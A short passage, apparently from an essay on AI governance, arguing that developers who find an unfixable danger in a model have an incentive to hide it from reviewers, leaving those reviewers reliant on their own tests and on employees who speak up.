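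A developer that has found a danger it can't fix would still have a reason to hide it. An honest report would block the whole release, and a safe harbor could change that only by letting a dangerous model out. In that case the reviewer would have to rely mainly on its own tests and on employees willing to speak up.
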